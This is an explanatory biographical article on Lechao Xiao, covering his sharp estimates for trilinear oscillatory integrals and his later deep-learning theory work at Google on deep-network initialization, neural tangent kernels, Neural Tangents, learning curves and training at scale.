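# Lechao Xiao: from harmonic analysis to deep learning theory at Google DeepMind

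## Career and mathematical training

Lechao Xiao is a mathematician who works on the theory of deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind image classifiers and language models. He trained in harmonic analysis, which studies functions by breaking them into waves and measures how operations change their size. In 2017 he left university mathematics for Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and as of July 2025 he worked at Google DeepMind. His work at Google includes a method for training networks 10,000 layers deep and the software library Neural Tangents. In his single-author paper *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024), Xiao questioned whether regularization should still guide the training of large language models. Regularization is any measure meant to reduce overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training examples too closely to do well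 on new ones.

### Education and posts

Xiao earned a BA in pure and applied mathematics at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, according to his Google Research profile, and then a PhD in mathematics at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. His dissertation, *Sharp estimates for trilinear oscillatory integral forms*, dates from May 2014. His adviser was Xiaochun Li, a harmonic analyst with whom he also wrote a paper.

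He then became a Hans Rademacher Instructor at the University of Pennsylvania in Philadelphia, a postdoctoral teaching post. His old university page lists courses from fall 2014 to spring 2017, including calculus, differential equations, complex analysis and computational linear algebra. He also announced there that he would become a research resident at Google Brain "this July". The announcement is undated, but the page lists the spring 2017 courses as current, so the move came in July 2017.

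The residency brought people from other fields into machine-learning research. Yasaman Bahri, a co-author of Xiao's first papers at Google, joined the same year from condensed-matter physics. Ben Adlam, a later co-author, joined in 2018 after a doctorate in applied mathematics, according to his Google Research page.

Xiao stayed on as a research scientist. In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. His Google Research profile, which still places him in the "Brain team", is out of date. NYU's notice for a seminar on 10 April 2025, *Rethinking conventional wisdom in machine learning* (2025), lists him at Google DeepMind, as does a conference paper from that July, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*.

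### The trilinear theorem

Xiao published the main result of the dissertation three years later in *Sharp estimates for trilinear oscillatory integrals and an algorithm of two-dimensional resolution* (*Revista Matemática Iberoamericana*, 2017). It concerns oscillatory integrals, which add up the values of a function multiplied by a wave. The positive and negative halves of the wave nearly cancel where it runs through many cycles, making the total small, but they do not cancel where the wave hardly changes. The usual problem is to find how fast the total shrinks as the frequency grows.

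Xiao's integral is

$$\Lambda_S(f_1,f_2,f_3)=\iint f_1(x)\,f_2(y)\,f_3(x+y)\,e^{i\lambda S(x,y)}\,a(x,y)\,dx\,dy .$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the frequency, and the function $S$, the phase, sets the shape of the wave. The factor $a$ is a smooth cut-off that vanishes outside a small neighbourhood of the origin. The functions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are arbitrary, and "trilinear" means that the integral depends linearly on each of them. Xiao measures their size by the $L^2$ norm, the square root of the integral of $|f|^2$, and looks for the largest exponent $\epsilon$ such that

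$$|\Lambda_S(f_1,f_2,f_3)|\le C\,\lambda^{-\epsilon}\,\|f_1\|_2\,\|f_2\|_2\,\|f_3\|_2$$

for every choice of the three functions, with a constant $C$ that does not depend on them or on $\lambda$.

What makes this hard is that the functions may themselves be waves, chosen to undo the oscillation. The phase $xy$ shows how completely they can succeed. Since

$$xy=\tfrac12(x+y)^2-\tfrac12x^2-\tfrac12y^2,$$

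one can put $e^{i\lambda x^2/2}$ into $f_1$, $e^{i\lambda y^2/2}$ into $f_2$ and $e^{-i\lambda t^2/2}$, with $t=x+y$, into $f_3$. These factors have absolute value one, so the norms do not change, and together they cancel $e^{i\lambda xy}$ exactly. The integral then has the same value for every $\lambda$, and there is no decay. The same trick defeats every phase that is a sum of a function of $x$, a function of $y$ and a function of $x+y$.

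Differentiation detects such phases. The derivative $\partial_y$ removes a function of $x$ alone, $\partial_x$ removes a function of $y$ alone, and $\partial_x-\partial_y$ removes a function of $x+y$. So the test is to compute

$$P=\partial_x\partial_y(\partial_x-\partial_y)S .$$

If $P$ is zero everywhere, the phase splits and the integral need not decay. If it is not, the relative multiplicity of $S$, written $\mathrm{mult}$, is the lowest degree of any term in the Taylor series of $P$, plus three for the three derivatives. Put differently, it is the lowest degree at which $S$ has a part that does not split. Xiao's theorem covers real analytic phases, those that equal a convergent power series near the origin, and gives the exponent as

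$$\epsilon=\frac{1}{2\,\mathrm{mult}} .$$

The exponent is sharp, which means that no larger one works for all functions, provided the cut-off is not zero at the origin.

| Phase $S$ | $P$ | Relative multiplicity | Exponent, three functions | Exponent, two functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $xy$ | $0$ | none | no decay | $1/2$ |
| $x^2y$ | $2$ | $3$ | $1/6$ | $1/4$ |
| $x^3y$ | $6x$ | $4$ | $1/8$ | $1/6$ |

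When $\lambda$ is one million, the factor $\lambda^{-\epsilon}$ is 0.1 for $x^2y$ and about 0.18 for $x^3y$. The degree of the phase alone does not determine the decay. For example, $x^2y+xy^2$ also has degree three but gives no decay, because it equals one third of $(x+y)^3-x^3-y^3$ and so splits into a sum of functions of $x+y$, $x$ and $y$.

The last column of the table covers the older problem without $f_3$, which Duong Phong and Elias Stein solved for analytic phases in the 1990s. Their exponent is $1/(2(1+\delta))$, where $\delta$ depends on the powers of $x$ and $y$ in $\partial_x\partial_yS$. When that derivative is a single term $x^py^q$, $\delta$ is the larger of $p$ and $q$. The phase $xy$ gives the best possible decay with two functions, although it gives no decay with three.

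The value $1/6$ comes from a short argument, whose basic strategy Xiao took from earlier work by Li. Suppose that $|P|$ is at least 1 on the region of integration. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality removes $f_3$, and squaring what is left produces two copies of the phase, one shifted against the other:

$$S(x,y)-S(x-\tau,\,y+\tau).$$

The shift $\tau$ does not change $x+y$. Because $P$ is the rate at which $\partial_x\partial_yS$ changes in this direction, the mixed derivative of the difference is at least $|\tau|$ in absolute value. For shifts smaller than $\lambda^{-1/3}$, Xiao uses no cancellation and bounds the contribution by the length of the range, about $\lambda^{-1/3}$. For larger shifts, a classical two-function estimate by Lars Hörmander gives the factor $|\lambda\tau|^{-1/2}$, which is also at most $\lambda^{-1/3}$. The square of the integral is therefore at most of order $\lambda^{-1/3}$,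 and the integral is at most of order $\lambda^{-1/6}$.

For a phase like $x^3y$, $P$ vanishes at the origin and the argument weakens there. Take a patch where $x$ and $y$ both have size about $r$ and $P$ has size about $r^d$. Cancellation gives the bound $(\lambda r^d)^{-1/6}$. A second bound, $r^{1/2}$, comes from the smallness of the patch and needs no cancellation. The first is the better one on large patches and the second on small ones, and they meet at $r=\lambda^{-1/(3+d)}$, where both equal

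$$\lambda^{-1/(2(3+d))} .$$

If $d$ is the lowest degree in $P$, then the relative multiplicity is $3+d$, which is Xiao's exponent. Square patches determine the exponent because of the third function. If $x$ ranges over a short interval and $y$ over a long one, $x+y$ still ranges over a long one, so stretching the patch does not produce a worse case. With only two functions, the widths in $x$ and $y$ can vary independently, and the worst case can be a long thin patch.

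To prove sharpness, Xiao lets all three functions equal 1 on intervals of length about $\lambda^{-1/n}$, where $n$ is the relative multiplicity, and 0 elsewhere. He can first absorb any lower-degree part of the phase into the functions, because it splits. The phase barely changes on a square this small, so the integral is about the square's area, $\lambda^{-2/n}$. The product of the three norms is about $\lambda^{-3/(2n)}$. Dividing the integral by this product gives about $\lambda^{-1/(2n)}$, which is the decay in the theorem.

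The question came from Michael Christ, Li, Terence Tao and Christoph Thiele, who had asked which multilinear integrals of this kind decay and at what best rate. They had already shown that some decay exists in this trilinear case. Xiao found the best rate for analytic phases and $L^2$ norms, and described his theorem as a partial answer. He considered an extension to higher dimensions "extremely challenging" when $P$ may vanish. With four or more functions of one variable, $L^2$ norms allow no decay, so the functions have to be measured in other ways.

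### Resolving the singularities

Balancing the two bounds requires knowing the size of $P$ at every point near the origin, which is trivial for $6x$. When $P$ has several terms, they can cancel along curves, making $P$ much smaller there than any one of its terms. Xiao's second main result in the paper is an algorithm for this problem, a form of resolution of singularities. It cuts a neighbourhood of the origin into finitely many curved triangles. On each triangle, after an explicit change of variables, $P$ behaves like a monomial, a single term such as $x^2y$.

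Each round starts from a diagram called the Newton polyhedron. To draw it, one marks the point $(p,q)$ for every term $x^py^q$ in $P$ and takes the convex region above and to the right of the marks. Each corner corresponds to a term that dominates somewhere near the origin. Each edge corresponds to several terms of equal size along curves $y=rx^m$, where the edge's slope determines $m$. Those terms can cancel only when $r$ is close to a root of a certain polynomial in one variable. The part of the plane where $r$ is away from the roots is "good" and needs no more work. The part near a root $r_0$ is "bad", so Xiao substitutes $y=(r_0+y_1)x^m$, which magnifies the narrow strip around the curve, and repeats the process with $x$ and $y_1$.

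His first worked example is

$$P(x,y)=(y-x)(y-x-x^2)$$

for $x>0$. It vanishes on two curves that touch at the origin. Away from the line $y=x$, $P$ is comparable to $y^2$ where $|y|$ is the larger coordinate and to $x^2$ where $x$ is. Near the line one sets $y=x+xy_1$, and the function turns into $x^2y_1(y_1-x)$. Away from $y_1=x$ its size is that of $x^2y_1^2$ or $x^3y_1$. One more substitution, $y_1=x+xy_2$, gives $x^4(1+y_2)y_2$, which near the origin is as good as the monomial $x^4y_2$. (The published text prints $x^3$ at this step, but the substitution gives $x^4$.) Two rounds of magnification have reduced a pair of touching curves to five regions with one monomial each.

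Such a procedure may never stop. If $P$ is a power of $y-(x+x^2+x^3+\cdots)$, every round removes one term from an infinite series and leaves a problem of the same form. If the rounds never end, there may be no neighbourhood of the origin on which they all work, and one would have to add up infinitely many estimates. The analyst Michael Greenblatt had already found an algorithm that terminates. It uses the implicit function theorem to find a better curve at every round, but that curve is often hard to compute. Xiao keeps the simple substitutions and shows that if the rounds go on long enough, the diagram settles into a single edge with a single repeated root. He then makes all the remaining substitutions at once, as one power series, which ends the process.

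Xiao then applies the cancellation bound and the size bound to each piece and adds the finitely many results. He used the same algorithm in a 2017 paper in *Advances in Mathematics* on one-dimensional oscillatory integral operators, which are another form of the two-function problem. The paper determines how fast the norms of these operators decay as $\lambda$ grows when functions are measured by $L^p$ norms, which use a power $p$ in place of the square. He also wrote two papers on bilinear Hilbert transforms, which integrate products of shifted functions against the weight $1/t$, one with Li and the other with J. Guo. With Philip Gressman, and later also Maxim Gilula, he studied the largest decay that multilinear oscillatory integrals can have. He continued to work on the subject after leaving Penn, and his paper with Gilula and Kevin O'Neill on oscillatory Loomis–Whitney inequalities appeared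 in 2021.

### Collaborators at Google

Most of Xiao's analysis papers have one to three authors, while his machine-learning papers usually come from a larger group with a stable core. ML Anthology lists 20 entries for him from 2018 to 2025, covering 19 papers because *Scaling Collapse* appears in both workshop and conference versions. Jeffrey Pennington is a co-author on 16 of the 20 entries, Jaehoon Lee on 10, Roman Novak on 9, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein on 8, and Samuel Schoenholz and Adlam on 5 each. One entry, on training language models with their own solutions to problems, has about forty authors, so being a co-author on it is weak evidence of close collaboration.

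Jiri Hron, a co-author of Neural Tangents, was a student researcher in Sohl-Dickstein's group at Google Brain and worked mainly with Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and Pennington. *Scaling Collapse* lists Pennington at Google DeepMind in July 2025, and Adlam is a senior research scientist there, according to his page.

Xiao is first author on five of the 20 entries and sole author of only one, a 2022 paper at the Conference on Learning Theory. The entries do not include his 2024 paper on regularization, which he also wrote alone.

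### Terms from machine learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the field Xiao joined as an emerging theory of the important properties and statistics of training. The theory mainly studies neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. A network is made of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. Each sum and its nonlinear function make up a unit. A network's width is the number of units in each layer, and its depth is the number of layers.

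A network's weights start out random, and the rule for drawing them is called the initialization. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The training loss is the average loss over the training examples. The test loss is the average loss over examples kept aside, and it shows whether what the network learned carries over to new data. The generalization gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

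The standard way to adjust the weights is gradient descent. Each step computes the slope of the training loss with respect to every weight, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, a step usually uses a small random batch of examples instead of all of them. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights.

A network with a single weight $w$ shows why the learning rate matters. Suppose its output is $w$ times the input, and the only training example has input 2 and desired output 6, so the correct weight is 3. The loss is $(2w-6)^2$. At $w=1$ the loss is 16 and the slope is $-16$. A learning rate of 0.05 moves the weight to 1.8 and cuts the loss to 5.76, and further steps bring the weight steadily closer to 3. A learning rate of 0.3 moves the weight past 3 to 5.8, where the loss is 31.36, and every later step increases the loss. Training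 converges only if the learning rate is below 0.25. This limit depends on how sharply the loss curves, which in a real network changes with the width, depth and initialization.

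## Theory of very deep and very wide networks

In his first papers at Google, Xiao studied how a network's depth, width and initialization determine whether it trains and what it learns. The theory applies in the limit of infinite width. In a very wide layer, the randomness of the individual weights averages out, so fairly simple formulas describe the whole network.

### Order and chaos in deep networks

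Each layer multiplies the signal by some factor, and over many layers even a factor close to one has a huge effect. For example, $0.99^{10{,}000}$ is about $2\times10^{-44}$, and $1.01^{10{,}000}$ is about $2\times10^{43}$. Gradient descent has the same problem because it computes the slopes of the loss layer by layer, from the output back to the input. If the slopes vanish on the way, the first layers do not learn, and if they explode, the steps become far too large.

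By 2018 engineers could train image networks with hundreds of layers, but only by using techniques such as residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. It was unclear whether these techniques made networks better or only made them trainable. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained networks of up to 10,000 layers without them by choosing the initialization carefully. Xiao, the first author, did the work during his residency, and the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

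Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) process images. Each layer holds a stack of image-like grids called channels. The layer computes each value from a small patch of the previous layer's grids, here 3 × 3 pixels, and applies the same set of weights, called the filter, at every position.

With many channels, each value in a random network is a sum of many independent terms, so it follows a Gaussian distribution. To describe a layer, one then needs only the variances of its values and the correlations between pixels, and a fixed formula carries these from one layer to the next. This is the mean field theory of the title. Its central quantity is

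$$\chi_1=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(h)^2\big],$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ sets the variance of the random weights, $\phi$ is the unit's nonlinear function and $h$ is a typical value entering it. Each layer multiplies the average squared slope by $\chi_1$ on the way back.

If $\chi_1$ is below one, the network is in an ordered phase, where the slopes vanish and all pixels drift towards the same value. If it is above one, the network is in a chaotic phase, where the slopes explode and neighbouring pixels lose their correlation. Signals can travel through arbitrarily many layers only on the boundary between the phases, $\chi_1=1$. Researchers had already found the same boundary for fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from all units in the layer below.

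On the ordered side, signals fade over a characteristic depth of $-1/\ln\chi_1$, which is about 100 layers for $\chi_1=0.99$. To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 600 layers, with many different weight variances, on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Training worked up to roughly six times the characteristic depth, and this limit closely followed the theory. The calculation treats the weights on the way back as independent of those on the way forward, although they are the same weights. Slopes measured in a random 100-layer network still agreed with the calculation.

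### Dynamical isometry and the delta-orthogonal initialization

Setting $\chi_1=1$ controls only the average squared factor by which a layer stretches small changes in its input. If every layer multiplies changes in one direction by 1.1 and changes in another by 0.89, the mean of the squares is almost exactly one, but after 100 layers the first change has grown about 14,000-fold and the second has shrunk to less than a hundred-thousandth of its size. A network trains fastest when it has dynamical isometry, which means that small changes in every direction keep roughly their size from input to output. Equivalently, the singular values of the matrix of derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs are all close to one.

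Orthogonal weight matrices can achieve dynamical isometry because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, whereas independent Gaussian weights cannot achieve it at any variance. The nonlinear function must also be nearly linear over the range in use, as tanh is near zero. ReLU, the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, does not meet this condition, and feedforward ReLU networks cannot achieve dynamical isometry, according to *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (2025).

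It was not obvious how to make a random filter orthogonal, and Xiao and colleagues used a construction from the wavelet literature. With it, a 4,000-layer network passed 60% test accuracy on MNIST after one pass through the data and reached 95% after about seven. With Gaussian weights of the same variance, the network was still below 60% after about 60 passes.

But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the test accuracy of these networks fell as they got deeper. At 8,192 layers it was only marginally better than that of a fully connected network. Fourier analysis, a basic tool of Xiao's old field, explained why. A filter whose random weights have the same variance at all nine positions blurs the correlations between pixels a little at every layer. In the Fourier decomposition, each spatial frequency has its own characteristic depth, and only the spatially uniform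 part survives indefinitely. The remedy was to put all the initial weight at the centre of the filter. For a 3 × 3 filter with 128 channels in and 128 out, the delta-orthogonal initialization works as follows:

1. Draw a random 128 × 128 orthogonal matrix $H$.
2. Set the weights at all nine positions of the filter to zero.
3. Put $H$ at the centre position.

At the start of training, each layer therefore rotates the 128 channel values at every pixel without using neighbouring pixels. All spatial frequencies pass through equally well. Training can then change the eight positions that start at zero, which lets the network use neighbouring pixels.

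With this initialization and $\chi_1=1$, tanh networks of 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 layers all trained, in a number of passes that did not depend on depth. The 10,000-layer network reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, where a 2,048-layer network with the earlier, spatially spread orthogonal filters had reached about 70%.

The extra depth did not improve test accuracy, which levelled off after tens or hundreds of layers. The best CIFAR-10 result in the paper, 89.9%, came from a network with only 50 layers, which had the advantage of working on full-size images. The deeper networks first shrank the images to 8 × 8 to save computation. Xiao and colleagues concluded that residual connections and batch normalization probably do more than make training possible. The initialization remained in use. *Sparser, Better, Deeper, Stronger* (2024) adapts it to sparse networks, in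 which most weights are zero, and cites its simplicity and influence.

### Training a very wide network

In 2019 Xiao turned to wide networks. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, a NeurIPS paper by Lee, Xiao and colleagues, showed that training follows a simple formula when every hidden layer is wide enough. Lee and Xiao were equal first authors.

Before training, the output of a very wide network is again a sum of many random terms. Its values on any set of inputs therefore have a joint Gaussian distribution, so the network is a Gaussian process. The covariance between two outputs depends only on the inputs, the architecture and the variances of the initialization. Radford Neal established this for a single hidden layer in 1994, and two groups, one led by Lee, extended it to deep networks in 2018. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian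 Processes* (2018), with Xiao as second author after Novak, covers convolutional networks.

To describe training, let $\theta_t$ be the list of all weights at time $t$ and $f_t(x)$ the output for input $x$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights gives

$$f_t(x)\approx f_0(x)+\nabla_\theta f_0(x)\,(\theta_t-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though not in the input. Its slopes $\nabla_\theta f_0(x)$ stay the same throughout training, and multiplying the slopes for two inputs gives the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

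$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_0(x)\,\nabla_\theta f_0(x')^{\top}.$$

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output on $x$. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced it in 2018 and proved that, in the infinite-width limit, it does not depend on the random draw of the weights and stays fixed during training. Lee and colleagues worked out what this means for the weights. They also extended the result to training steps of finite size and showed that it does not require the special scaling of the weights used in the 2018 proof.

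The decay of the training error follows in two steps. Let $f_t$ now stand for the outputs on all training examples, $y$ for the desired outputs and $\Theta$ for the matrix of kernel values between examples. With a squared loss and very small steps at learning rate $\eta$, the weights move at the rate $-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f_0^{\top}(f_t-y)$. Multiplying by the slopes turns this into the rate at which the outputs move:

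$$\frac{df_t}{dt}=-\eta\,\Theta\,(f_t-y),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f_t-y=e^{-\eta\Theta t}\,(f_0-y).$$

The eigenvectors of $\Theta$ split the error into independent components, and each shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01. At $\eta t=100$, the first component has shrunk to a negligible $e^{-100}$ of its initial size, while the second is still at $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The second doesn't fall to 1% until $\eta t\approx460$.

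A larger learning rate $\eta$ helps only up to a limit. The theorem requires $\eta$ to be below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, which is about 1.98 here, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Just below this limit, both components shrink by about 2% per step and reach 1% of their initial size after about 230 steps. If $\eta$ is below the limit and $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive, the gap between the real network and the linear model stays of order $1/\sqrt n$ or less throughout training, where $n$ is the width. Each weight moves very little, but the many small changes add up to a substantial change in the output.

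In experiments, the linear model was accurate at practical widths. It closely tracked a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained to distinguish horses from planes on 256 CIFAR-10 images. It also tracked a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set. These tests used small learning rates. At a fixed width, the approximation error grew with the amount of data. It could also become much larger late in training when the loss was cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification.

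Specialists took weeks or months to work out such kernels by hand for each architecture. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2020) automated the work with *Neural Tangents*, an open-source Python library. The user writes down a network layer by layer, and the library translates each operation into the matching operation on kernels. It computes the Gaussian-process kernel and the NTK of the infinitely wide network, then uses them to calculate the predictions the network would make after any amount of training, without training it. For architectures with no exact formula, it estimates the kernels by averaging over random finite networks. Novak, Xiao and Schoenholz are listed as equal contributors to the paper.

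### Finite networks against their infinite limits

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Lee led a large comparison of finite networks with their infinite-width limits. Schoenholz, Pennington, Adlam, Xiao and Novak contributed equally. The team trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 with small learning rates and no regularization, and computed the predictions of the corresponding kernels with Neural Tangents. The table gives test accuracies. "Pooling" means that the network averages each channel over the whole image before its last layer.

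| Architecture | Finite network | NTK | Gaussian-process kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 48% | 58% | 59% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 57% | 67% | 67% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80% | 77% | 78% |

The kernels were clearly more accurate than finite fully connected networks. Most of this advantage came from removing the randomness of the starting weights, because averaging the outputs of 64 separately initialized finite networks also gave 58%. The finite convolutional network with pooling was more accurate than its kernels. Without pooling, the kernels were more accurate until Lee and colleagues trained the finite network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and also stopped training early. This raised the network's accuracy to 67% with standard weight scaling and 76% with NTK scaling.

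Large learning rates and weight decay break the correspondence between the finite network and its kernel. When the learning rate exceeds the theorem's limit, the linear model diverges, but a real network can move to a region where the loss curves less sharply and keep training. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, while the usual penalty in kernel regression in effect pulls them towards their starting values. Both practices tended to improve accuracy, usually by one or two percentage points, so engineers often prefer settings that the theory does not cover.

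Without pooling, using the same filter at every position has no effect on an infinitely wide convolutional network's predictions. Lee and colleagues conjectured that finite networks benefit from this sharing only when they are far from the kernel limit. In their tests, a narrow network with weight decay performed much better on shifted images than a wide one, which did about as badly as a fully connected network.

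### The objection that a fixed kernel learns no features

Many researchers believe that deep networks succeed because their hidden layers learn new features, meaning useful descriptions of the input. If the kernel never changes, the network can only recombine the random features it began with. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says of the NTK, "This cannot be the crux of deep learning." Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, made the same objection to infinite networks trained by Bayesian inference, whose kernel is also fixed.

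Most recent assessments agree that the NTK limit, in which the kernel stays fixed, misses feature learning. Simon and colleagues conclude that it is not the right infinite-width limit to study. Infinitely wide networks do learn features under other scalings of the weights and learning rates. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that when a network learns features, its kernel shifts towards the target function, which can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) report that the field's attention has moved from the fixed-kernel regime, known as "lazy" training, to the dynamics of feature learning.

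The proofs also apply only at extreme widths. The main theorem of *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) requires $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ units even for small examples. That width is sufficient for the guarantee but may not be necessary, and in Lee and Xiao's experiments, networks with about 2,000 units agreed well with the theory. The more serious problem is that practical networks often train with settings that take them outside the regime the theory describes, whatever their width.

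St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, partly defend the NTK. They point out that each hidden unit's change during training vanishes as the width grows, but the combined change of all units in the layer need not. If each of $n$ units moves by $1/\sqrt n$, the squares of the movements still add up to one. They argue that the division into "lazy" and feature-learning networks is too simple, and that the NTK remains a good baseline. This weakens the claim that nothing happens in the hidden layers, but it does not overturn the 2019 theorem, and the infinitely wide network still predicts with a kernel fixed at the start of training.

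Great depth causes a separate problem. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz described in 2020 how an infinitely wide network's predictions on new inputs stop depending on the data as the network gets deeper. St-Arnaud and colleagues show that ReLU networks can avoid this if depth increases slowly enough as the dataset grows and training stops at a suitable time.

### Learning curves and architecture

In *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how the test error of regression with a fixed kernel depends on the amount of data, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. They split the target function into spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of waves, of which there are about $d^r/r!$ of degree $r$. As the data increase, the model learns one degree after another, and everything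 of higher degree acts as noise. When the number of examples is close to $d^r/r!$, there are roughly as many examples as unknown coefficients of degree $r$, so the data barely determine the fit and noise distorts it badly. The test error can therefore have several peaks, which for $d=100$ lie near 100, 5,000 and 167,000 examples. Around each peak, more data can make the model worse. The peaks flatten out if the regression uses a large enough penalty or the kernel gives enough weight to higher degrees. The proof assumes that the higher-degree part of the target is random. Xiao, Hong Hu and Theodor Misiakiewicz contributed equally.

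In his single-author paper *Eigenspace Restructuring* (2021), Xiao used infinitely wide networks to explain why convolutional architectures need less data. An infinitely wide fully connected network needs about $d^r$ examples to learn a polynomial of degree $r$, wherever its variables lie in the input. With $d=10$, that means about 100 examples for $x_0x_8$ and 10,000 for $x_6x_7(x_6^2-x_7^2)$. In a convolutional network, the amount of data needed depends on the sum of two numbers, one for the degree of the interaction and one for the distance between the interacting inputs. Xiao measures this distance by the shortest tree that connects the inputs to the output through the layers. The second polynomial has a high degree but involves only two neighbouring inputs, so a suitable deep convolutional network learns it about as easily as $x_0x_8$. Interactions that are both high-degree and long-range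 still cannot be learned with a fixed amount of data or computation. The kernel is fixed in this analysis, so the reduction in data comes from the architecture alone, not from feature learning.

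## Studies of how training changes with scale

In the infinite-width theory, the width grows while the length of training stays fixed, but engineers who build larger language models increase the width, the depth and the amount of training text together. From 2023, Xiao's published work turned to this kind of growth and to what experiments on small models can predict about large ones. He is not the first author of any of the four main papers.

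He is also 30th of the 40 authors ML Anthology lists for *Beyond Human Data* (2023), which studies self-training on mathematics and programming problems. In self-training, a language model learns from solutions it has generated. Avi Singh, Rishabh Agarwal and John D. Co-Reyes led the project.

### Scaling laws and compute-optimal training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Its size is the number $N$ of its parameters, most of which are weights. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's loss to its size, data or training compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the curve

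$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ is a floor that no model can go below, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow.

Training takes about $C=6ND$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget $C$ a larger model sees less text. The loss is lowest where

$$\frac{aA}{N^{a}}=\frac{bB}{D^{b}} .$$

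Compute-optimal training means splitting the budget at this point. Because the two exponents are similar, model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size in three ways and found that it grows as $C^{0.46}$ to $C^{0.50}$. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had made an influential estimate of $C^{0.73}$, which favours much larger models trained on less text.

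The result became known as the Chinchilla rule, which is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a budget of $1.21\times10^{20}$ operations, the rule gives a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20.2 billion tokens, since $6\times10^9\times20.2\times10^9$ is about $1.21\times10^{20}$. The same budget could train a model with 4 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens, or one with 250 million parameters on 81 billion tokens, but both would end with a higher loss. With four times the budget, the best choice is about 2 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens.

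Chinchilla, the model used to test the rule, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used the same compute as that of Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

The rule minimizes the training loss for a given training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to use, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

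### Reproducing large-model failures in small models

Large language models sometimes failed to train with settings that had worked at smaller sizes, and most researchers cannot afford to repeat such runs. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that small models fail in the same ways when the learning rate is high enough. Xiao is third of 16 authors on the paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024.

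Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use a mechanism known as attention to pass information between tokens. An attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query $q_i$ of one token with the key $k_j$ of another through the attention logit

$$z_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the list of numbers in each vector. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer outputs the average of the values with these weights. Logits of 1 and 2 give weights of 27% and 73%. If both logits are ten times larger, the second token gets more than 99.99% of the weight. The layer then looks at a single token and almost stops learning where else to look.

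Queries and keys tend to grow during training, and when both double, the logits quadruple. QK-norm prevents this by rescaling each query and key to a standard size before comparing them:

$$\hat q=\frac{q}{\mathrm{RMS}(q)},\qquad \hat k=\frac{k}{\mathrm{RMS}(k)},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(q)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d_h}\textstyle\sum_i q_i^2}.$$

The logit then cannot exceed $\sqrt{d_h}$, which is 8 for $d_h=64$, unless the model also learns a factor that multiplies it. Wortsman and colleagues used a variant that also subtracts the mean. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues had already used the method to rescue an image model with 22 billion parameters.

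To compare models, the team trained each one at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and measured how far the final loss was, on average, from the best of the seven, which they called learning-rate sensitivity. Without QK-norm, training broke down at lower learning rates as models grew, but with it, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully even at 0.3. Sensitivity still rose with size, and it rose faster when the team added depth than width.

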